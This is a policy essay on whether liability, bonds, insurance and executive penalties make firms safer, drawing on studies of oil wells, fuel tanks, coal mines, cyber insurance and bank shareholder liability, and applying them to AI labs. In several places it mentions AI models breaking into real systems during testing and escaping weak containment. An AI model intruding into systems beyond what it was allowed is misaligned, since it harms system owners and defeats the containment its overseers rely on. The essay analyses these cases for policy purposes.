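The law professor Gary Schwartz separates the strong claim that liability produces the level of care economic models predict from the modest claim that it produces some extra care. The evidence does not support the strong claim, but it gives reasonable support to the modest one, at least for companies. However, van Rooij and Brownlee reviewed the research in *Does Tort Deter?* and called it inconclusive.

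### Why there is so little evidence about disasters

All these researchers studied harms that happen often and cost a company a small part of its wealth. They had little choice, because a statistical comparison needs many accidents.

Suppose 1.54% of patients suffer a safety incident, as in the military data. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, researchers would need about 105,000 patients in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase in that rate. A large hospital system can supply that many in a year or two.

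In the running example, tests cut the chance of a $20 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%, which is a far larger change. Yet researchers would need about 1,500 releases with the tests and 1,500 without them to have the same chance of detecting the effect. They should expect about 18 disasters over those releases, costing $360 billion in total, so no society would or should wait for that evidence.

The results for smaller harms may not apply to catastrophes. A hospital deals with malpractice claims every year, so its managers and insurers can learn what carelessness costs. An AI lab could skip its tests for years without a disaster and conclude that they were unnecessary. It would also be unable to pay full damages for a very large harm. But executives may worry more about one event that would destroy the company than about a steady stream of small claims. The existing studies cannot show which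 effect is stronger, so they are much better evidence about AI break-ins and faulty agents than about catastrophes.

### How to find out for AI

Some AI harms happen often enough that a change in their rate could be measured. In the test records that Anthropic reviewed, Claude had broken into real systems in about one run in 23,500. If a liability rule halved that rate, a simple before-and-after comparison would need about 1.1 million runs in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. In practice it would need more, because one mistake in a test environment can cause several break-ins. Labs run enough tests for this, and the same method would work when an agent damages a customer's data or spends money without permission.

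A fall in the rate would not prove that the rule worked, though. Models change so quickly that the number of break-ins could double or halve for reasons unrelated to the law. Researchers would need a comparison group, as they had in the hospital studies, but one would be hard to find because a lab usually releases the same model everywhere. If one state's liability rule made that model safer, people in every other state would benefit too, so a comparison between states would show no effect even though the rule had worked.

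The EU's new product liability directive offers one way around this. It covers individuals' losses but not those of businesses, so researchers could check whether harm to individuals falls faster than harm to companies using the same models over the same months. This comparison would probably understate the effect, because many safeguards protect both groups. Member states can also differ on the defence for undiscoverable defects, but those differences would be more useful for studying local products than models sold across the EU.

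Deployers may be easier to study than frontier labs, because there are thousands of them and many operate in only one state. If a state made businesses strictly liable for their AI agents, researchers could compare incident rates there with those of similar businesses in neighboring states, before and after the rule. The study would resemble Zabinski and Black's in design. It would measure how deployers respond, but a developer with billions of dollars at stake might respond differently.

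Outside auditors could measure AI labs' precautions as well as harm. They could record how long a lab tests each model before release, how often it confirms that a test environment is sealed, and how quickly it stops a run after an alert. They should also measure how often models refuse harmless requests, to catch defensive behaviour that makes nobody safer.

Auditors would have to count the failures, because a lab that faces new liability may become less willing to report its own. They would have to run the same search on a random sample of logs each time, starting a year or two before the rule takes effect. California's incident reports would not be enough, because they cover only critical incidents and so would miss most of the small failures that such a study needs.

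## Do bonds and insurance make risky firms safer?

When a hazard takes decades to make anyone ill, a large company can protect itself from lawsuits by making the work safer, or by handing it to a small company that will have closed before the claims arrive. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for signs of the second response in the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to more small companies entering risky industries. Because they counted companies and not injuries, their study doesn't show whether the work became more dangerous after it moved.

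Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared accidental releases of pollution with the liability that each state's clean-up law imposed on polluters. Releases were rarer and less severe under strict liability, which is some of the more direct evidence in its favour. But in strict-liability states, smaller firms were associated with more releases, perhaps because they had specialised in riskier processes. Alberini and Austin note that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so the dangerous work may have gone to existing ones.

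Oil companies often sell old wells before it is time to plug them (seal them to prevent leaks). NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells changed hands more often than valuable ones, and the buyer was usually smaller than the seller. Wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged within five years if they had been sold. Some of these sales make sense because a small company with low costs can keep a poor well going for longer, but that doesn't explain why wells that produce nothing stay unplugged.

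A frontier lab could do something similar by paying a small contractor to run its most dangerous tests. One contractor, Irregular, has already run hacking tests for several labs, though nothing suggests the labs hired it to avoid liability.

### Texas makes every driller post a bond

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post a bond or similar security, which the state could use to plug their wells if they went bankrupt. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002, and could not delay because the state had assigned the renewal months. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this staggered start to compare producers that already had a bond with those that did not yet need one.

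The requirement raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points. Among long-established producers, 28% of the smallest fifth left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better records. During the changeover, small producers' best leases changed hands about three times as often as usual, so the good wells mostly kept producing under new owners.

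The environmental results in Boomhower's data are large:

- Producers leaving the industry had abandoned about 16 wells a month for the state to plug. Afterwards they abandoned about three.
- Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%.
- Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas out of control, fell by 69%. Compared with the trend in neighbouring Louisiana, they fell by 51%.

The evidence on abandoned wells is stronger than the evidence on blowouts. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual producers, so he compared statewide totals before and after the law. He also started counting in June 2001, nine months before anyone had to post a bond, so the law could have caused the whole fall only if producers began to change early. He checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas changed in those two years and found them mostly procedural.

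The bonds were small compared with the cost of plugging a well, which is $20,000 to $40,000 according to Oil & Gas Watch, an environmental news site. A producer with ten wells or fewer could post $25,000, which might pay to plug one of them. A producer with 100 wells or more posted $250,000, or at most $2,500 a well.

But the smallest fifth of producers each took in less than about $27,000 a year, so even the smallest bond was close to a year's revenue. A guarantor would also want to know whether such a producer could repay the guarantor. The requirement barely affected the largest producers, and their violations did not change.

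The bond amounts date from the early 1990s, according to Oil & Gas Watch. In May 2025, Texas still had nearly 8,900 wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. When the company Weatherly went bankrupt, it left the state responsible for almost all of a $10 million shortfall, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Weatherly's top executives had received $8.6 million the year before.

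Some of the producers that left may have been careful ones. In 2003, supporters of looser rules told legislators that many small producers could not get a bond at a reasonable price, according to the Texas legislature's House Research Organization. Insurance had become more expensive after September 11, 2001, for reasons unrelated to oil wells.

### Underground fuel tanks in Michigan

Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required American petrol stations to show they can pay for leaks from underground tanks, normally with at least $1 million of cover. Private insurance was expensive, so many states set up public funds instead. An owner paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new or had been rusting for 30 years, and fuel taxes paid for most of the clean-ups.

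By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) compared what happened next in these two states and in Indiana, which also kept its fund.

Private insurers charged according to risk. One later charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Owners who replaced an old tank therefore paid less for insurance each year.

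| | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because new federal standards forced owners to upgrade their tanks. Michigan also started with the highest rate, so it had further to fall. But its actual rate ended up 27% lower than the figure of about 3.5 it would have reached if it had fallen by the same proportion as Illinois's. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

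About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open, which removed old tanks faster than stations in the other two states. The rest came from stations that closed. Those in Michigan had leaked more than those in the other two states, though Michigan did not lose more stations.

This is a cleaner test than most studies of insurance, in which careful owners usually choose different policies from careless ones. Here almost every owner used the state fund while it existed, because taxpayers covered most of the cost. Owners also had reason not to hide leaks to keep their premiums down, because they faced fines of $11,000 a day and anyone who bought the site would probably test the soil.

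The public funds could have made owners take more care, since owners were supposed to meet the federal standards to qualify. Officials said states did not always enforce this requirement, because refusing to pay would leave leaked fuel in the ground. A government that insured AI developers could face the same problem after a disaster, when refusing to pay would hurt the victims.

A later paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), explains why insurance suited these businesses. A small station can escape a large fine by going bankrupt, and it can ignore a safety rule if inspectors rarely come, but it has to pay an insurance premium every year to stay open.

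### Bonds that were too small, and a guarantor that was too weak

American coal companies must post a bond before they mine, so that a regulator can restore the land if they don't. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that companies forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. Regulators had not yet worked out the cost of the rest. The bond was too small in about three in ten of the cases with a known result.

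Bonds fell short when companies departed from their approved mining plan or caused water pollution that the estimate had not included. Regulators can ask for more money later, but a struggling company may not have it. In 2014 Utah's regulator asked a company to add $195,000 to a $445,000 bond. The company had filed for bankruptcy the year before and never paid.

Some coal companies set no money aside and only promised to pay for the work themselves. These promises made up $1.2 billion of the $10.2 billion in bonds in 2017. Such a promise is worthless if the company goes bankrupt, which is when the regulator needs the money. GAO advised Congress to end the practice and reported that Congress had not done so by February 2026.

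A bond from a guarantor also fails if the guarantor can't pay. Macey, Baer and Drall (2026), in *Too Liable To Regulate*, describe how stronger insurers left the coal business as it declined. Indemnity National took their place and now backs about 70% of West Virginia's coal bonds. In 2022 it guaranteed 472 mines, of which only 49 were producing much coal. When one large mine operator laid off its workers in 2020, the state had good reason to collect on the operator's bonds but decided not to, because the claim would probably have bankrupted Indemnity National.

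Macey and colleagues call such companies "too liable to regulate", because officials stop enforcing the law when they fear having to pay for the clean-up themselves. They recommend bonds that cover the full cost in liquid assets from the start. Setting the size of such a bond is much easier for a mine than for an AI model, because an engineer can estimate the cost of restoring the land before mining begins.

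### Insurance that changed little

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking, is the closest existing product to the cover AI developers would need. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it has done little to reduce the risk. Companies kept most attacks secret and attackers kept changing their methods, so insurers had few reliable records. In 2019 and 2020, insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, in which hackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. The insurers then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

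Cyber insurers mostly judge a company's security from a questionnaire, which can show that the company uses encryption but not whether the encryption is set up properly. They base the premium largely on revenue or industry, so better security earns little or no discount. An insurer that asked harder questions could lose the customer to a competitor.

Insurers didn't learn much from their own claims either. They often supply lawyers to manage the response to a breach, and those lawyers may prefer not to record which safeguards were missing, because victims could use that record in court.

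There is some evidence that insurers make firms safer. The online magazine Tech Policy Press credits nervous cyber insurers with spreading multi-factor authentication, which asks users for something besides a password. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it but say insurers often don't know which safeguards work best. Insurers can therefore spread precautions that experts already recommend, but they are less likely to discover new ones. That weakness is more serious in AI, where experts disagree about what works. A reply published by the Institute for Law & AI is more hopeful, but it too calls for intervention in the market.

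The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found a similar pattern in directors' and officers' insurance. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), they interviewed people who sell these policies, buy them or handle claims on them. Insurers considered a company's governance when they set the price, but they rarely monitored it afterwards or required changes. The executives who choose the policy are also protected by it, and they have little reason to pick an insurer that would interfere with their decisions.

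Compulsory car insurance may have increased traffic deaths, even though car insurers have excellent data on accidents and charge bad drivers more. Cohen and Dehejia found that deaths rose when compulsory insurance led more drivers to buy cover.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the Michigan result. Michigan's station owners already had cover that cost almost nothing, so private insurance made carelessness more expensive for them. An uninsured driver who buys a policy no longer has to pay for most of the damage she does, and the insurer can't watch her drive. A frontier lab with billions in assets is more like the driver if a policy covers its first losses. It is more like the station owners if the policy covers only harm the lab could never have afforded to compensate.

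### Why some cases worked

| Case | What the insurer or guarantor could see | Size of the cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas drillers | Finances and safety record | Close to a year's revenue for the smallest, trivial for the largest | Fewer abandoned wells, violations and blowouts |
| Michigan fuel tanks | Each tank's age, material and past leaks | $1 million, about eight times an average clean-up | Over 20% fewer leaks |
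| Coal mines | The approved mining plan | Often less than the clean-up cost | Some land left for the public to restore |
| Cyber insurance | Mostly questionnaires | Cautious limits and high deductibles | Little improvement in security |

Insurance worked best for fuel tanks. Insurers had years of leak records, which still predicted leaks well because steel rusted no faster than before. They could also judge most of the risk from facts that an owner could not easily fake, such as a tank's age. No known fact about an AI lab predicts its accidents as well as a tank's age predicts leaks.

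The threat of losing cover also mattered, because Texas drillers and Michigan station owners could not operate without it. By contrast, a company that finds cyber insurance too demanding can usually buy a less strict policy or go without.

Texas improved partly because weak companies closed and stronger ones took over their wells. That would be harder to repeat among frontier labs, which are already large. If an insurer refused to cover one lab, that lab's customers would move to the few others, which might not be any safer.

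### The AI insurance market in late 2026

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use optional standard clauses to exclude harm from generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) from a business's general liability policy. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, wrote the clauses. One version removes cover for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation.

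Some insurers wanted broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI, for several kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' insurance. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that W. R. Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators to approve AI exclusions.

State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests, according to a report in The Information cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That seems too strong, since businesses have kept adopting AI agents. They may be carrying more of the risk themselves, or leaving it with the people their agents could harm.

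Businesses can buy separate cover for some of these risks. Weil notes that the German insurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for chatbot errors. Some cyber policies now cover security failures caused by AI. Most of this cover suits deployers, whose losses are fairly small and frequent, so insurers can build up the records they need.

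There is much less cover for frontier labs. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure far lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times the $300 million reported for OpenAI.

If the lab in the running example bought $300 million of cover on top of its own $5 billion, running the tests would cut a fairly priced premium from $3 million to $600,000. The insurers Trout spoke to would charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. If the tests cut that price by 80%, the lab would save between $14 million and $24 million. It would need to save $60 million on premiums before the tests were worth their cost, which would take between $750 million and $1.25 billion of cover. Trout expects the private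 market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

Insurers could still reduce risk by requiring safeguards, as they did with multi-factor authentication. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, has written a safety standard called AIUC-1. A business can have its AI agent tested against the standard and use the certificate to get insurance. This resembles the Michigan system because it gives insurers something to check besides a questionnaire. But AIUC-1 certifies agents that businesses sell or use, whereas the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI.

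Weil argues that safeguards against small losses would prevent many large ones too. He points out that the failures in the OpenAI case, weakened safeguards and poor containment, could also lead to a catastrophe. This is persuasive for models that escape their tests, since insurers could learn from minor break-ins, but less so for biological weapons, because a model might help someone start an epidemic without first causing a small, insurable accident.

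He also suggests how insurers could keep up with fast-changing models. Policies could last a year, and a major new training run or the release of a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment, though assessors would still have to detect what had changed.

Thousands of companies buy cyber insurance, but there are so few frontier labs that an insurer could afford to send engineers to each one to read its test logs. Cyber insurers never had records like the logs Anthropic searched for break-ins. A lab might refuse to share its logs and look for a less demanding insurer, unless the law made inspection a condition of cover or required every lab to use the same insurer.

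A single insurer could demand more from the labs, but it would also concentrate the risk. After a disaster at one lab, the government might be in West Virginia's position, unable to collect in full without bankrupting the insurer of all the other labs.

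## Do executives take fewer risks when they stand to lose personally?

Few executives of modern companies have had to pay for a failure themselves, so the best evidence on whether executives take more care when their own money is at stake comes from American banks before 1933. Shareholders in those banks usually owed extra money if their bank failed, and many of the people who ran the banks owned large stakes in them.

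### Double liability

From 1817 until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who held a share with a face value of $100 lost what she had paid for it and could owe depositors and other creditors up to another $100. Senator John Sherman, who helped design the national banking system, said the purpose was to stop shareholders and directors from "engaging in hazardous operations".

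Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026), in *Bank Governance*, give an example of the problem Sherman had in mind. A bank has assets worth $30 and owes its creditors $30. It can spend $10 on a gamble that has a 10% chance of paying $80 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble returns only $8 on average, but the shareholders would take it because their shares are already worth nothing. Double liability would change their choice if the bank's shares had a total face value of $10.

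| | Gamble succeeds (10%) | Gamble fails (90%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, limited liability | Gain $70 | Lose nothing | Gain $7 |
| Their bank's creditors | Lose nothing | Lose $10 | Lose $9 |
| Shareholders, double liability | Gain $70 | Pay $10 | Lose $2 |
| Their bank's creditors | Lose nothing | Lose nothing | Lose nothing |

Double liability is useful for research because shareholders paid only after the bank had failed, too late for the money to keep it open. If banks with double liability failed less often, the most likely reason is that the people running them behaved differently.

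*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) tested this on about 4,200 banks in the Great Depression. It compared state-regulated banks in six states with ordinary limited liability, including New Jersey and Missouri, with banks of similar size in neighbouring states that imposed double liability. Distress was 29% more common among the banks with limited liability. They were 20% more likely to close for good and 69% more likely to be taken over, which was a common way to deal with a failing bank. National banks had double liability in every state, so the study could also use them to check that one state's economy had not suffered more than its neighbour's.

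In 1928 the banks with limited liability had not borrowed more or held less cash than the others, so a regulator who checked only those measures before the crash would have seen no difference. These banks may have made riskier loans, which a balance sheet does not show, or taken bigger risks once their losses began. Nervous depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw their money.

Older studies mostly point the same way. *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) found that between 1900 and 1915, banks under stricter liability held fewer risky assets and were less likely to buy more of them when their net worth fell, which is when a gamble is most tempting. *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* suggests that British banks whose shareholders owed more after a failure also took less risk between 1878 and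 1912.

Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability during widespread distress. He found fewer bank failures in states with limited liability in banking crises. But he compared whole states, which can differ in many ways, so the comparison of similar banks in neighbouring states seems more reliable.

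The strongest contrary evidence comes from comparing New York, which had double liability, with New Jersey, which did not. In *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) found no sign that double liability led banks to hold more cash or capital before the Depression. They suggest that depositors watched their bank less closely because they knew shareholders would have to help repay them if the bank failed.

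Shareholders in California's state banks had unlimited liability during the Panic of 1893. *Choosing To Fail* (Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee, 2026) linked bank presidents to census records to see how they responded to the panic. A president's personal exposure and wealth helped to explain which banks closed voluntarily, in good order, before they failed. Personal exposure mattered less at national banks, which had double liability.

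A lab's chief executive with that much to lose might also withdraw a dangerous model before it did harm. But in California, unlimited liability made lending fall further in the downturn, which probably hurt some borrowers who would have repaid. An executive who risked losing everything might likewise hold back models that were safe enough to release.

During the Depression, many shareholders who had played no part in running their banks had to pay under double liability when they were already short of money. Their resentment helped end the rule after 1933, and deposit insurance and closer supervision replaced it. A similar rule for AI labs would make outside investors liable as well as the executives who approve releases.

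Double liability might not be strict enough, either. In the running example, it could raise the shareholders' maximum loss from $5 billion to $10 billion if the shares had a face value of $5 billion. The tests would then save shareholders $80 million on average, still less than the $100 million cost of testing.

### Married bankers in New England

Double liability applied to every shareholder, but *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies managers separately. In nineteenth-century America, a husband traditionally gained control of much of his wife's property, so his creditors could take it if he could not pay his debts. New laws in New England protected the wife's property from those creditors, which limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers with equally rich households could therefore have very different amounts to lose,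 depending on when they married.

The study covered the years from 1867 to 1880, which included a long depression. Banks whose managers had married after a law was passed borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit their losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression. The effects were largest for bankers whose liability had fallen most.

Age may explain some of the difference, because bankers who married later were probably younger on average and younger men may take more risks. But age alone would not easily explain why the effects grew with the amount of protection. These findings are probably the closest evidence on AI executives, because they concern the decision-makers' own household wealth. The bankers took more risk even though the laws protected only part of their household wealth, which suggests that a penalty can affect an executive's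 decisions without ruining her.

Banking and AI development still differ in large ways. A New England banker could watch a borrower fall behind on payments, while a lab may get no warning before a model does something harmful. Bankers also make loans regularly and see many fail, so they have a better idea of the risk.

### Why large shareholdings did not help in 2008

Bank executives had a great deal to lose in the 2008 financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 95 American banks whose median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times his total pay for 2006. If having more to lose made executives more careful, the banks whose chief executives had the most to lose should have done better in the crisis.

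If anything, banks whose chief executives had more to lose personally did worse in the financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each chief executive's stake by how much money he gained or lost when the share price moved. A stake one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between executives) was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008, and a return on equity (profit relative to the shareholders' investment) 10.5 points lower in 2008.

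The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crash, and they lost fortunes. Fahlenbrach and Stulz infer that the executives had not expected the crash and had taken risks they thought would benefit shareholders.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that these losses leave out the money executives had been taking out for years. They added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, made from bonuses and share sales.

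| Top five executives, in January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | Over $300 million | Over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options, 2000–2008 | About $1.1 billion | About $850 million |
| Total cashed out | About $1.4 billion | About $1 billion |

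Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, lost $931 million on paper between the peak of the share price and the bankruptcy. Yet the executive teams at Lehman and Bear Stearns both took out far more cash than their holdings had been worth in 2000, and neither bank clawed back any bonuses. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since they kept so many shares, but argue that the chance to cash out on short-term results still gave them a reason to accept a larger risk of disaster later.

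These findings are compatible, because the executives lost enormous sums in 2008 but still did well over the whole period. The findings are also consistent with the evidence on double liability. Shareholders gain from success, and their shares can never be worth less than zero. Double liability makes them pay more after a failure without increasing their gains from success. A larger shareholding can therefore encourage the same gamble that double liability discourages.

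In the running example, skipping the tests leaves the lab's shareholders $60 million ahead on average. An executive who owns 1% of the lab gains $600,000 from that, and one who owns 10% gains $6 million. Giving an executive more shares would therefore make her even less willing to test.

#### Pay after the crisis

After 2008, regulators encouraged banks to pay executives in shares that they could not sell for several years. Becht and colleagues think this made matters worse. An executive who must wait five years to sell still gains more if the bank takes a large risk and succeeds.

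Becht and colleagues point to Credit Suisse, which had deferred pay, clawback clauses and more capital than regulators required. In 2017, after shareholders complained about pay, the bank stopped using its capital strength to judge executives' performance and put more weight on shareholders' returns. It also raised the number of shares its chief executive had to hold from 350,000 to 500,000. In 2021 the bank lost $5 billion when one client, Archegos, collapsed, and in 2023 it had to be rescued. Over ten years it had paid out more than 33 billion Swiss francs in variable pay while making a total loss of 2.1 billion. Becht and colleagues doubt that rules like Britain's for senior managers would have saved it.

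Credit Suisse's collapse is a less clear case than they suggest. Its shareholders lost almost everything too, so bad management might explain the collapse as well as a gamble with creditors' money does.

Becht and colleagues propose paying bank executives partly in their bank's debt, which loses value if the bank gets into trouble but gains little when a gamble succeeds. This would help less at an AI lab, because a lab can harm outsiders without coming close to defaulting on its debt. Holding that debt would give an executive a reason to prevent such harm only if the lab was likely to have to pay for it.

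### What clawbacks have changed

Clawbacks resemble double liability more than shares do, because they make an executive pay after a failure without adding to her gains from success. Most of the research covers companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily, before the SEC's Rule 10D-1 required listed companies to have them.

*The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* (Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu, 2012) found that companies corrected their accounts less often after they adopted a clawback, which could mean that the accounts had become more accurate. *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (DeHaan, Hodge and Shevlin, 2013) found that financial reporting improved at companies that adopted a clawback, compared with similar companies that had none.

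But in a 2015 study, *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, Chan and colleagues found that executives had switched to another way of making profits look better, and that the total amount of manipulation did not fall. Executives relied less on generous accounting estimates, which could lead to a correction and so to a clawback. Instead they cut spending on things like research, which raises this year's profit and breaks no accounting rule.

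A lab's clawback could have the same weakness. If it applied only after an incident that the law required the lab to report, an executive could still save money by neglecting dangers unlikely to cause such an incident.

The added effect of Rule 10D-1 is hard to measure because nearly all listed companies had to adopt a clawback policy by December 2023, which left few similar companies without one for comparison. Researchers could compare companies that had a strict policy before the rule with those that did not, but the early adopters may have been more careful to begin with.

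All these clawback studies measure how executives report profits, not whether fewer workers die or fewer products hurt people when executives could lose their pay. An executive may find it much easier to correct accounts than to make a complicated technology safe.

### Prosecutions after deaths at work

The evidence on prosecuting individual managers is thin. There seems to be no good study of whether accidents become rarer after a manager goes to prison. Such cases are uncommon and often follow disasters that also lead to new rules and more inspections, so it would be hard to tell whether the prosecution caused any later drop in accidents.

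In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A jury later convicted Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the company that owned the mine, of conspiring to break mine safety rules. The offence was a misdemeanour, and the judge gave him a year in prison, the most the law allowed.

Two weeks after that explosion, 11 workers died on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The oil company BP pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4 billion. Prosecutors charged BP's two supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges, and nobody went to prison for the deaths.

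Australian courts have convicted individuals under newer laws, but mostly people who ran small businesses. A Queensland court sent one owner to prison in 2022 after a generator fell from the forklift he was driving and killed his friend. The chief executive of a large company is usually much less directly involved in an accident, which makes her harder to convict and perhaps less worried about prosecution.

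### Executives who think the risk is small

The bank chiefs of 2008 kept their shares because they did not expect a crash. A penalty that depends on a disaster has little effect on someone who thinks the disaster won't happen.

The $625 million clawback in the running example is calculated for an executive who knows how much skipping the tests adds to the risk. If she believes it adds a tenth as much, the clawback would have to be $6.25 billion to deter her. A penalty for skipping the tests could stay the same, because she knows whether she ran them, whatever she thinks of the danger.

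The threat of a large loss could also make an executive question her own optimism. California's bank presidents seem to have considered local economic risks when they decided whether to close. But the chief executives of 2008 also had strong reasons to look for danger and still missed it.

Giving someone else the power to block an executive's risky decisions may help. Becht and colleagues describe research by Ellul and Yerramilli on 72 large American bank companies. Those with stronger risk management before 2008 had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses in the crisis. The most important measure was the chief risk officer's pay as a percentage of the chief executive's, which is a rough sign of authority and averaged 31%. Cautious banks may have been more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, so the officers may not account for all of the difference. Lehman removed its chief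 risk officer in 2007, reportedly because of opposition to its risky investments.

Australia may offer the best chance to test whether the threat of prison makes work safer. Its states adopted workplace manslaughter laws in different years, including Queensland in 2017 and Victoria in 2020. Researchers could compare injury rates before and after each law, much as Boomhower did with the Texas bonds. Deaths are probably too rare to show a clear change, so researchers would have to count serious injuries as well. They should also look at large companies separately, because AI executives have more in common with the executives of those companies than with small-business owners who do the physical work themselves.

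A lab could run a smaller test itself. Before each release, its board could ask every senior executive to estimate the chance of serious harm. It could then penalize some executives' pay for skipped precautions and others' pay for harm. If, among those penalized for harm, only the executives who gave higher estimates became more careful, the penalties would be failing to influence the less worried executives, who most need a reason to check. The board would have to keep the estimates confidential, or executives might give whatever estimates their lawyers advised.

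## Does the threat of payment lead to concealment, withdrawal or evasion?

A company can cut what it pays for accidents without making its product safer. It can keep quiet about the accidents, stop offering the product, or arrange for someone else to be liable. Companies in other industries have done all three, and each response would weaken the case for making AI developers pay.

### Hiding the mistake

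On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That crew's company warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other companies, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

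The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation groups opposed it because they thought the agency had manipulated or left out data they gave it for an earlier study of near collisions (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). In 1976 the FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA passed on reports of crimes and accidents, but removed the names from all the others before studying them.

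At first, a report filed in time protected everyone involved in the incident from FAA discipline. The agency's head tried to end this "blanket immunity" in 1979 because he thought it prevented the FAA from enforcing its rules, but had to compromise after protests. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, the agency can still find that someone broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, the person has had a clean record for five years, and the report arrives within 10 days.

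NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports, and accepts that nobody can know how many accidents they prevented. The immunity protects people only from a regulator's penalties, so an airline can still have to pay the victims of a crash. A similar scheme for AI could let a lab's engineers report a near miss in confidence without taking away anyone's right to compensation.

#### Doctors who admit errors

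Fear of lawsuits may explain less of doctors' silence about errors than people assume. *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* (Gallagher et al., 2006) surveyed doctors in the United States and in Canada, where patients sue less often, and found similar attitudes to telling patients about errors. Doctors who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. However, doctors' survey answers may not match what they do.

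Admitting errors could still be expensive. Studdert and colleagues (2007) predicted in *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* that telling patients about errors would lead to more claims, because most injured patients never sue and some don't know that anyone made a mistake. The organisations that had not noticed Claude in their systems also didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

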